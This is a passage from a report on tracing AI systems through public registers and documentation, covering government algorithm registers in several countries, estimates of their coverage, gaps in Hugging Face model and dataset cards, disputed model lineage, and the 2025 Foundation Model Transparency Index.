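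### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose a register has n1 systems, an outside list has n2, and m systems are on both. N is the unknown total. The register holds a share n1 / N of all systems. If the outside list is a fair sample of the same systems, the register should hold about the same share of that list. So m / n2 = n1 / N, which gives

N = n1 × n2 / m.

The overlap between a register and an independent list can be used to estimate the total number of systems in use. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. If the register has 100 systems, the outside list has 80 and 20 are on both, the estimated total is N = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400, and the register's estimated coverage is 100 / 400 = 25%. The two lists together contain 160 different systems, so an estimated 240 are on neither.

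Coverage is also m / n2, here 20 out of 80. Calculating the coverage rate alone therefore doesn't require the size of the register, which helps when the register includes organizations that the outside list does not. The estimate of the total is rough when the overlap is small. In this example, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 260 to 510 systems, even if every assumption holds. In practice, these assumptions tend to fail in the following ways.

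| Assumption | How it tends to fail | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same kinds of system | The outside list includes systems that the register's rules exempt | Too high |
| The set of systems stays the same | Agencies retire some systems and add others between the two counts | Too high |
| Whoever compares the lists can match the entries | One list uses the product's name and the other the project's | Too high |
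| Every entry is a real system in use | A list includes abandoned pilots or software that is not AI | Too high |
| Being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other | Prominent systems get onto both lists | Too low |
| | Journalists look specifically for what the register omits | Too high |

Prominence is the hardest problem to rule out. Suppose that 200 of the 400 systems are well known and 200 are obscure. The register has 40% of the well-known systems and 10% of the obscure ones, 100 in total. The outside list has 35% and 5%, 80 in total. The expected overlap is then 29 instead of 20, and the formula gives about 276 systems and coverage of 36%. The list sizes and the true coverage of 25% haven't changed, but the estimate misses most of the obscure systems. This error is the more dangerous one for tracing because it makes a register look more complete than it is.

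### The Netherlands

The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in 2022 for municipalities as well as central government. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested its coverage in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). The auditors asked 70 central government organizations to list the AI systems they were using or had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied, naming 433 systems. Only 22 of these (5%) were in the register.

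The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, of which only 120 were in use. Another 167 were experiments still under way, and the organizations had stopped using or testing 141. Coverage of systems in use was between zero and 18%, with the upper figure assuming that all 22 registered systems were among the 120. The register also did not have to include every system. Government policy was to publish the "impactful" ones by the end of 2025, and about two thirds of the 433 mainly served internal processes.

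Other features of the study probably make coverage look better than it was. The Court relied on what the organizations reported and did not check whether their lists were correct or complete. It left out military and national security systems, and officials' private use of tools such as ChatGPT. The organizations that answered the questionnaire also fill the register, so any system they had not recognized as AI would be missing from both.

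*Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the Dutch open-government campaign group Open State, gives an even lower coverage figure but uses a weaker method. The developers of a Dutch impact assessment had estimated that each public body has ten impactful algorithms on average. Open State multiplied that by 1,600 public bodies to get 16,000. On December 2, 2024, the register had 610 entries, of which 286 were labeled impactful, or just under 2% of the estimated total. Nobody had counted the algorithms in use, and the coverage figure would double if the average were five instead of ten.

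Open State's tallies of the register itself are more reliable. Municipalities had supplied 430 of the 610 entries, but only 114 of the 342 municipalities had published anything. The ministries had published 22 entries in total, and five of the 15 ministries had published none. A Dutch municipality with no entry has usually not taken part in the register, so an investigator cannot conclude from the missing entry whether it uses algorithms.

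The register has since grown from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 in September 2025, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Even if all 1,000 were impactful, they would be about 6% of Open State's 16,000. The Dutch government (2025) acknowledged that more work remained, and said that central government bodies had agreed to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The ministry also asked the government's internal auditors to test how complete the register is and how good its entries are.

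### California's report of zero

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to inventory every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. The department surveyed nearly 200 state entities and concluded in 2025 that there were none. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, compared that conclusion with two publicly known facts: the state uses algorithms to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and it had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people.

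The two-list formula cannot be used here because it divides by the overlap, which is zero. Finding one system in use is still enough to refute a reported count of zero. The journalists' examples cannot be used to estimate how many systems the agencies missed, because reporters chose them for being well known.

A year later the department reported six systems in use, including some that agencies had failed to report the first time, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*. Their purposes include estimating whether prisoners will reoffend, screening unemployment claims for fraud, running remote exams at California State University and detecting students' use of generative AI, according to a local newspaper account, HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*. At least two of these uses closely match what reporters had pointed out in 2025.

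The definition was broad enough to cover these systems. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) quotes the law as covering systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect. That is broader than the US federal "principal basis" test and closer to what critics of that test want. The first California report suggests that broader wording achieves little if each agency decides which of its own systems meet the definition and nobody checks.

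The law also exempts the courts and the University of California, among others. Stocktonia (2026) reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and writes research memos. Someone who suspected that such a tool caused an error in a court order would find no record of it in the state's report, and the omission would be legal. CalMatters is now compiling its own inventory of automated decision systems in state and local agencies. Once finished, it could serve as the second list to compare with the state's report, as long as exempt bodies are excluded.

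### Britain and Canada

British public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools and how officials use them, following a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, calls the standard internationally renowned as best practice. But Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025) reports that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found departments had published only a relative handful of records by January 2025, nearly a year after the standard became mandatory for them.

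Later counts disagree. In July 2025, a minister told parliament in a written answer that the number was over 70 (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). That November, another minister in the same department gave it as "over 36" (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). The lower figure is probably out of date, since the number had risen from 33 to more than 80 by October, according to a post on an AI auditing firm's website (Werner, 2025, *UK Parliament Warns Government Risks Falling Behind on AI Adoption*).

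All of these are counts of records, and calculating a coverage rate also requires a count of tools. The legal charity Public Law Project keeps its own register of automated tools in British government, which is the kind of outside list the method requires. Government contracts could supply another, but they name a supplier and a service and often don't specify whether the product contains AI, so matching them to records would require judgment. The ATRS also applies only to tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with the public, so comparing it with all AI contracts would understate its coverage.

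Sarah Munby, the senior official at the technology department, told the committee in January 2025 that "there's more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly. A summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) says that the department has moved most of its deadlines for carrying out the committee's recommendations from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later, mainly because staff and money are short and the work has to be built into structures across government.

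Canada's newer federal register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in full operation, according to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025). The government has promised public consultations in 2026 to improve it. Academics had already built a list, the Tracking Automated Governance register, which had 303 applications in Canadian government agencies according to Western News (2024).

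Estimating the coverage of either list requires knowing how many systems appear on both, as well as the totals of 400 for the official list and 303 for the other. The formula would give about 600 systems in all if 200 were on both lists, and about 1,200 if only 100 were. Any such estimate would probably be too low, because the lists are unlikely to be independent. The Government of Canada assembled its register from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. Outside researchers generally depend on the same kinds of document, so a system that never appeared in any of them would be missing from both lists.

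Assembling a register from existing documents, however, does not depend on each agency's willingness to fill in a form. Canada started with more than 400 systems, while California started with none. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggests tracking the number of entries over time and linking each entry to related documents, such as the system's algorithmic impact assessment. Those links would help an investigator more than a longer list of names would.

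### Missing notices in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, regulates private employers rather than government agencies and creates no central list. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for race and sex bias each year, publish the result and post a notice with the job listing. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%).

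These rates do not measure compliance, because the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope or may use no tool at all. If a fifth of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 78 should have posted an audit, and the 18 reports would amount to 23% compliance. If all 391 used covered tools, compliance would be under 5%. The students could not tell which figure was closer, and a rejected applicant could not tell from a missing audit whether software had scored her.

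In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The law firm DLA Piper's note *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to *Local Law 144 statistics*, on the website AI Audits USA, city inspectors found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance among the same companies, so differences in the sample cannot explain the gap. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

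### The European Union's database

The EU is building a register whose entries are better linked to each other than those in the US federal inventory. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text of the governing law, the EU's AI Act, with this year's amendments marked. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must register itself and any stand-alone high-risk system before putting the system on the market. High-risk areas include hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The entry gives the system's trade name and any other reference that allows it to be identified and traced, its purpose, the countries where it is available, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it.

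Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, and their entry must include the web address of the provider's entry. An investigator could therefore go from an agency to the exact product, or from a faulty product to every public authority that has registered it. The US federal inventory has no field that allows either step. But private companies do not have to register the systems they use, so a search starting from a faulty hiring tool would find the city governments that use it but miss the banks and supermarkets. The form also has no separate field for a general-purpose model inside the product.

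Most of the database will be open to the public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can consult, and critical infrastructure systems will be registered nationally. As with the IRS's criminal investigation tools, outsiders will have the least information about the systems whose results people may have most reason to contest.

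Under the Act, a system in a high-risk area is exempt from the strict rules if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. Providers must still register these systems in the database. The Commission proposed ending that duty in the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026, but Parliament and the Council restored it and simplified the content of the entries, according to the legal briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). Had the proposal passed, a provider could have taken its product out of the database by its own decision, and outsiders would have had no list of such decisions to examine.

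The amendments also delayed the database's usefulness. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they are now in force, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) lists the new dates for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. Systems that governments already use have a later deadline. The Dutch auditors, writing under the original timetable, said all high-risk AI in government must comply by August 2030. Until then, an older system's absence from the database will be weak evidence that nobody uses it.

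### Why systems go unlisted

Some omissions come from honest uncertainty about definitions. Three Dutch organizations that used AI to compare fingerprints put it in three different risk classes: minimal, limited and high. The Court of Audit notes that the class depends on the purpose, which may have differed between them. In Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Dutch government accepts researchers' finding that agencies may not recognize all the tools they use for risk selection, which means picking out cases for closer inspection, because the line between ordinary selection and risk selection is unclear.

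Of the 287 Dutch systems in use or under development, the organizations rated 155 as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. In *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), an English summary of the study, Netherlands Court of Audit vice-president Ewout Irrgang says that organizations have an incentive to choose the lowest class because it spares them the requirements attached to the others. He wants outside oversight of the ratings. The study does not establish that anyone misclassified a system on purpose, and many of the systems transcribe speech or search documents. But a register that is compulsory only for risky systems will tend to omit borderline ones.

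Agencies also overlook some systems because they buy them from others. The Dutch organizations had bought 83 of the 287 systems, or 29%, from outside suppliers, sometimes as part of existing software. One organization told the auditors that bringing in AI without knowing it was becoming a real possibility. The IRS had the same experience with its identity-checking contractor. In Britain, suppliers must give departments enough information to complete an ATRS record, but Murray, answering parliament, mentioned exemptions for commercially sensitive material.

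Agencies also risk little by leaving a system out. In September 2025 the Dutch interior ministry decided it was too early to make registration a legal duty, preferring agreements with departments and a set of standards that auditors could check. Open State found that officials tended to treat openness about algorithms as a risk, which is understandable because an entry can attract criticism while an omission usually goes unnoticed. A legal duty helps only if somebody inspects, and the duty alone was not enough in California or New York City.

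Even a complete register would not help someone who does not know that an algorithm was involved. Dutch agencies told the researchers who studied risk selection in 2025 that their decision letters do not disclose that an automated selection led an official to examine the case, although some agencies are working to change this. In March 2025, parliament asked the government to inform people whenever such a selection led to a decision about them, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). Such a notice, with a link to the register entry, would give people a starting point for tracing the decision back to the algorithm.

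## What model cards and system cards leave out

Once an investigator knows which model a system runs on, they can consult the developer's documentation. Models that anyone can download usually have a model card on a sharing site, while commercial models have a system card or technical report on the developer's website. Researchers have analyzed cards in bulk on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and scored the leading companies against checklists.

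### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face displays the text file that comes with each model under the label "Model Card". It encourages uploaders to follow the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues but does not check what they write. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) turned that proposal into a scoring guide and applied it by hand to cards from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and elsewhere. The Hugging Face sample was 20 of the 100 most downloaded models and 30 others with more than 5,000 downloads a month. Most teams used the term "model card" without providing meaningful and comprehensive documentation. The cards gave especially little information about how developers had collected their data, what the evaluation statistics meant and what concrete ethical measures they had taken. Because the sample favored popular models, the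 average card was probably worse.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted model cards across all of Hugging Face. On October 1, 2022, the site had 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them had a card. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but its counts work out to 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so popular models usually had one.

Liang and colleagues, who also tested whether adding cards to 42 models raised their downloads, used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

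| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section was completed in 74.3% of model cards, but this is less useful for tracing than it looks, because only 32.7% of those sections covered the training data. Many of the others gave technical settings. About one card in four (0.743 × 0.327 ≈ 0.24) therefore had any information on the data. Only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses warned against improper or out-of-scope uses. Without such a warning, an investigator has little basis for deciding whether a deployment went beyond the developer's intended uses.

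More models have cards now. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. They also traced families of models, in which developers adapt a published model and others adapt the result. Cards further down a family tend to be shorter and to contain more text from templates or software. This makes it harder to trace a product's behavior back to its origins, because the model in a product is often a late descendant.

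### Why a later study found fuller cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports much higher rates from 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias, and a similar share covered out-of-scope uses. Interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's outputs, was the only rare topic, at about 20%.

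The share of cards that covered evaluation was 15% in Liang and colleagues' study and over 90% in the later study by Mamirov and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Mamirov and colleagues wanted a range of model types and sizes and do not say they sampled at random, while Liang and colleagues included every abandoned experiment that had a card. Among the 100 most downloaded models in the earlier study, the share was already 47%.

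The counting rules probably explain much of the rest. Mamirov and colleagues counted a topic as present even if the card only mentioned it in general terms. Cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but seldom gave any detail. A keyword search for sections can also miss information under an unusual heading. The 100 cards together used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. An investigator searching many cards for the same fact faces the same difficulty.

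A larger and more recent count gives little sign that documentation improved between 2022 and 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a tool that gathers the available facts about a model into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list modeled on the component lists that software companies keep. The tool found information on technical limitations for 16.7% of the models, close to the 2022 figure of 17.4%. It found datasets for 39% and a safety risk assessment for 10%.

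Some of the tool's results are clearly too low. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but other researchers regularly find such statements, so the tool probably couldn't extract them. It did record a name and a version for every model. A downloadable model is therefore easier to identify than to understand, at least while the investigator still has its published name.

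*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards for 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and other documents. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models then trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training process or the results. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate after release, for example by monitoring it or retraining it when conditions changed. The sample is too small to estimate how common this omission is across Hugging Face, but even the praised cards described the model at release and were of little help in understanding its later behavior.

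### Missing and false parents

Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from another model. Uploaders can name this parent in a field called "base model". An investigator needs the parent's name to check whether a fault came from the parent, or to find the descendants of a faulty parent.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licenses, found that 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had the parent-model field filled in. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that an earlier mapping project found no documented parent for more than 60% of models on the site. Neither figure gives the share of missing links, because some models were trained from scratch and have no parent.

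A few missing links can hide most of a model family. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM base model with 146 known descendants. Only two of its 18 direct descendants have descendants of their own, so the other 128 models all trace back to IBM's model through those two. If the uploaders of those two had left the base-model field blank, a search starting from IBM's model would have found 16 descendants instead of 146.

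When a model card's field for the parent model is blank, the card's text sometimes names the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests this on 2,055 cases with a known parent, using a simple program that ignored the field and listed the models named in the text. The list included the right parent in 54.3% of cases, and in nearly all of those the parent was the first model named. The rate may be lower for cards with no recorded parent, since a developer who skips the field may not mention the parent in the text either.

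A record can link a model to its parent without saying how the developer changed the parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives the example of a model that one developer fine-tuned (trained further on new data) and another then quantized (stored with less precise numbers to save memory). If the second step has no label, a reader can see that the models are related but not how. The label is useful because a quantized copy should behave much like its parent, including its faults, while fine-tuning can remove or add faults. The paper's method predicts missing labels better than simpler methods do. An investigator can use a prediction to decide where to look first, but it is weaker evidence than a developer's statement.

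Hugging Face does not verify the field, so a stated parent can be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir recount three disputes over models' origins. In 2024, other developers compared the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Reflection-70B with those of existing models and found that the claims made for it did not hold up. Also in 2024, it emerged that the makers of Llama3-V had substantially copied another team's model. In 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group measured how a certain property of the weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. These cases show that false or disputed origins occur, but not how often.

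Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares samples of a model's weights with those of 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false matches. Fifteen models are too few to establish an error rate. The method also needs published weights and cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs.

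Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 28% of the publishers and 31% of the users traced a model's origins beyond its immediate parent, and both groups named undocumented base models as an obstacle. Most people invited did not respond, and those who did may care more about the subject than those who didn't.

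### Scores for the leading developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of disclosure by the companies behind the best-known commercial models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and the company's policies. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their flagship model, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge the results.

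| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Slight fall |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

The average score was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history and suggests that commercial pressure does not force companies to be secretive. The scores are for flagship models as of May 2025, so they are well over a year old.

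An investigator needs only some of the 100 indicators. Of the 13 companies, the following numbers disclosed the facts most relevant to a trace:

| Information | Companies disclosing it |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| The main channels through which they distribute the model | 9 |
| Which other models it derives from | 7 |
| How they number and retire versions | At most 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
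| Detailed statistics on how much people use it | 0 |

All 13 companies keep a change log, but at least six do not explain their versioning. Customers of those six may see from the log that something changed but be unable to tell whether it affected the version they were using.

A published card can still omit basic information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on Wan and colleagues' indicators about the model itself, which include its size, components and architecture, even though many of these companies publish a model card or technical report. Wan and colleagues conclude that the usual documents are inadequate.

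Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. The other nine may have published late, published too little or published nothing. If a harmful output appears in a model's first weeks, an investigator may therefore have no risk results from before release to compare it with. Some companies also disclosed less about newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company detected and punished misuse, but the card for o3, its flagship in 2025, said much less about this. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

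Anthropic withheld information for 27 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. This argument is reasonable for computing power and architecture but much weaker for version names and dates of changes, which disclose little about how a company built its model.

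### How much the scores really fell

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behavior. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and they averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Wan and colleagues report that the average for eight of the nine returning companies fell about six points, from 52.9 to 47.1.

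Those six points reflect both harder questions and less disclosure. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Yet IBM and Writer gained many points under the new questions, so lower scores were not inevitable.

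Wan and colleagues also found companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but had since stopped. Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch, but it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models. This matters for tracing because a customer who isn't told about a new version cannot record when it replaced the old one. Mistral's fall has a different cause, since its 2024 entry was for a downloadable model and its 2025 entry was for a closed one.

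The rise in the average score from 2023 to 2024 is just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information, while in 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new facts in them. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. More cooperative companies are probably more open anyway, but the three yearly averages partly measure companies' willingness to write a report.

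### What happens after release

Use after release is among the most opaque areas of the index. Companies earned on average 25% of the points for data on usage and 29% for impact, a category that includes naming the main products, businesses and government contracts that use the model. They scored about the same on computing power (26%) and clearly lower only on the properties of the training data (15%).

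A forward trace needs exactly this information, but even a company with full marks would not disclose enough of it. The index covers only the top five products or customers in each category, and a faulty model may have thousands. Developers may also lack the information themselves. IBM and Writer, which scored highest on usage data, stated that they lack information from their customers about how much and for what purposes people use their models. A company can still earn a point for such an admission if it names the party that holds the information. This tells an investigator whom to ask, but the developer of a faulty model may still be unable to list every place it runs.

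### Agents that share a model

The products built on these models have even less documentation. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents. They used public sources and did not test the agents. They invited the companies to correct the results, and four made substantive corrections. They found no public information for 135 safety entries. The share of safety entries missing was 66% for agents that businesses configure for their own workflows, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants.

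Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Each comes from the company that developed its underlying model. For the other 26, readers can at best consult the underlying model's documentation. But an agent also has instructions, tools, memory and permissions, any of which may cause failures that testing the model alone would not reveal.

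Nearly all the agents rely on the same three model families, so a fault in one model may appear in many products at about the same time and in different forms. One company's customers might find a wrong entry in a sales database, while another's might find a mistaken purchase.

The shared dependence can also help an investigator. If several unrelated products fail in the same way and all use the same model, the model is the likely cause. If only one fails, the investigator should look first at what its company added to the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can also concentrate on a few models.

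However, such comparisons require the exact model version, and a family name covers many versions. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among models from different providers, so two customers of the same product may be running different models. HubSpot's Breeze agents use only OpenAI models, but the product picks the model automatically. A business reporting a failed task might have to ask HubSpot which model handled it. According to Staufer and colleagues, the platform in such cases cannot foresee every use, and the customer has no way to inspect the model's behavior.

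Some failures are hard to trace even to a product. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven agents publish stable identifiers that a website's owner can check, but six identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. An owner who checks the logs after finding damage to a site might mistake a visit from one of those six for a human's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets the owner confirm that a visit came from it.

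### Whether disclosed information is true or useful

All these studies count disclosures, but a disclosed fact may be false, vague or irrelevant. In the clearest example, Erfan and colleagues found that the description field was filled in for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.2%) had meaningful content beyond a placeholder. Some of the missing content may again be due to the tool, which could have failed to copy real descriptions. Either way, a count of completed fields would have made the documentation look nearly perfect.

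Scores also depend on which facts the researchers look for. Besides the 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models by having three language models vote on whether public documents covered each topic. xAI scored about 80%, whereas Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The two studies scored different versions of xAI's Grok model, and they also had different priorities. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks such as cyberattacks, and 4% to the model's version, its version history and the models it depends on. An investigator could hardly do without those last three facts, but a company could omit them all and still score 96%.

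The counts can also be too low. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that had not written reports. For each company, the agent found information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on an average of eight. The 13 companies' responses to their first scores raised the average by almost ten points. Some of the information that seemed to be missing was therefore public but hard to find, though the distinction may matter little to an investigator in a hurry.

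The counts still have some use for tracing, because a missing fact stops a trace whether or not the other facts are accurate. If only seven of 13 companies disclose which models theirs derive from, the documents of at most seven could lead an investigator to the right parent model, unless the researchers overlooked some disclosures. Someone would have to compare the documents with the models themselves to find the actual number.

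### Legal duties to document models

Most of this documentation began as a voluntary practice, but governments have started to require some of it. California has enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties from August 2, 2026. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet these obligations. A company may sign the Code or show that it complies in another way.

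By December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the Code in full, and xAI had signed it in part. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed. The eight signatories averaged 11.2 points higher in the Transparency Index than the other five companies. Wan and colleagues do not credit the Code with this difference, which came out too late to have much influence on the scores. They did notice an effect on content when Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the Code, to its safety framework. One of the index's leaders also helped write the Code.

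The European rules will probably help regulators more than the public. According to Wan and colleagues, the Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they have documented. A company can therefore keep thorough records and satisfy the regulator without giving users anything to consult. Mistral signed the full Code and scored 18. The main exception is training data, which every developer covered by these rules must summarize publicly, whether or not it has signed the Code.

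## Dataset documentation and the tracing of data into models

An investigator tracing a model back to its data needs to know which datasets the developer used and whether they have known faults. If the investigator starts from a faulty dataset instead, they need a list of every model trained on it. Dataset cards can help with both, but only if someone has written them and developers state which datasets they used.

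### Dataset cards and license labels

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) counted 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card, but nearly half of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had any documentation. As with model cards, the documented datasets were the popular ones, accounting for 95.0% of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections that the site's community recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads.

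The recommended sections cover where the data came from, who compiled it and what its limits are. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, although an investigator looking for a fault would probably read it first. The outline has no place for a version number or for the models that use the data.

The more recent *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 Hugging Face datasets. All of them have an identifier and a date of last change, but only 12.9% have a task label and 10.2% a language label. These labels are searchable tags rather than card text, so the figures don't show whether dataset cards have improved since 2023. They do suggest that an investigator can rely much more on what the site records automatically than on what uploaders add themselves.

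Developers often don't disclose which datasets they used to train a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Pepe and colleagues, which found that developers had disclosed the training datasets for 14% of 159,000 Hugging Face models. Erfan and colleagues found a higher share, 39%, partly because they excluded models with few downloads. In their data, 65% of models that cited a research paper had dataset information, compared with 35% of the others.

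Even a good dataset card can mislead someone who needs to know about one part of the data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a collection covering four countries and four languages. Its documentation is otherwise exemplary, but it describes the collection as a whole. Agreement on the labels in the Kenyan part was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a developer who used only that part could easily have overestimated its reliability.

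An auditor can check the accuracy of a dataset's documentation by comparing its license label with the terms the dataset's creators set. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts examined 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models, and found that hosting sites often gave no license and that the licenses they did give were often wrong. A license has little to do with how a model behaves, but it is one of the simpler facts to copy correctly, so these errors cast doubt on the documentation of harder ones, such as how the data was collected or filtered.

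### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

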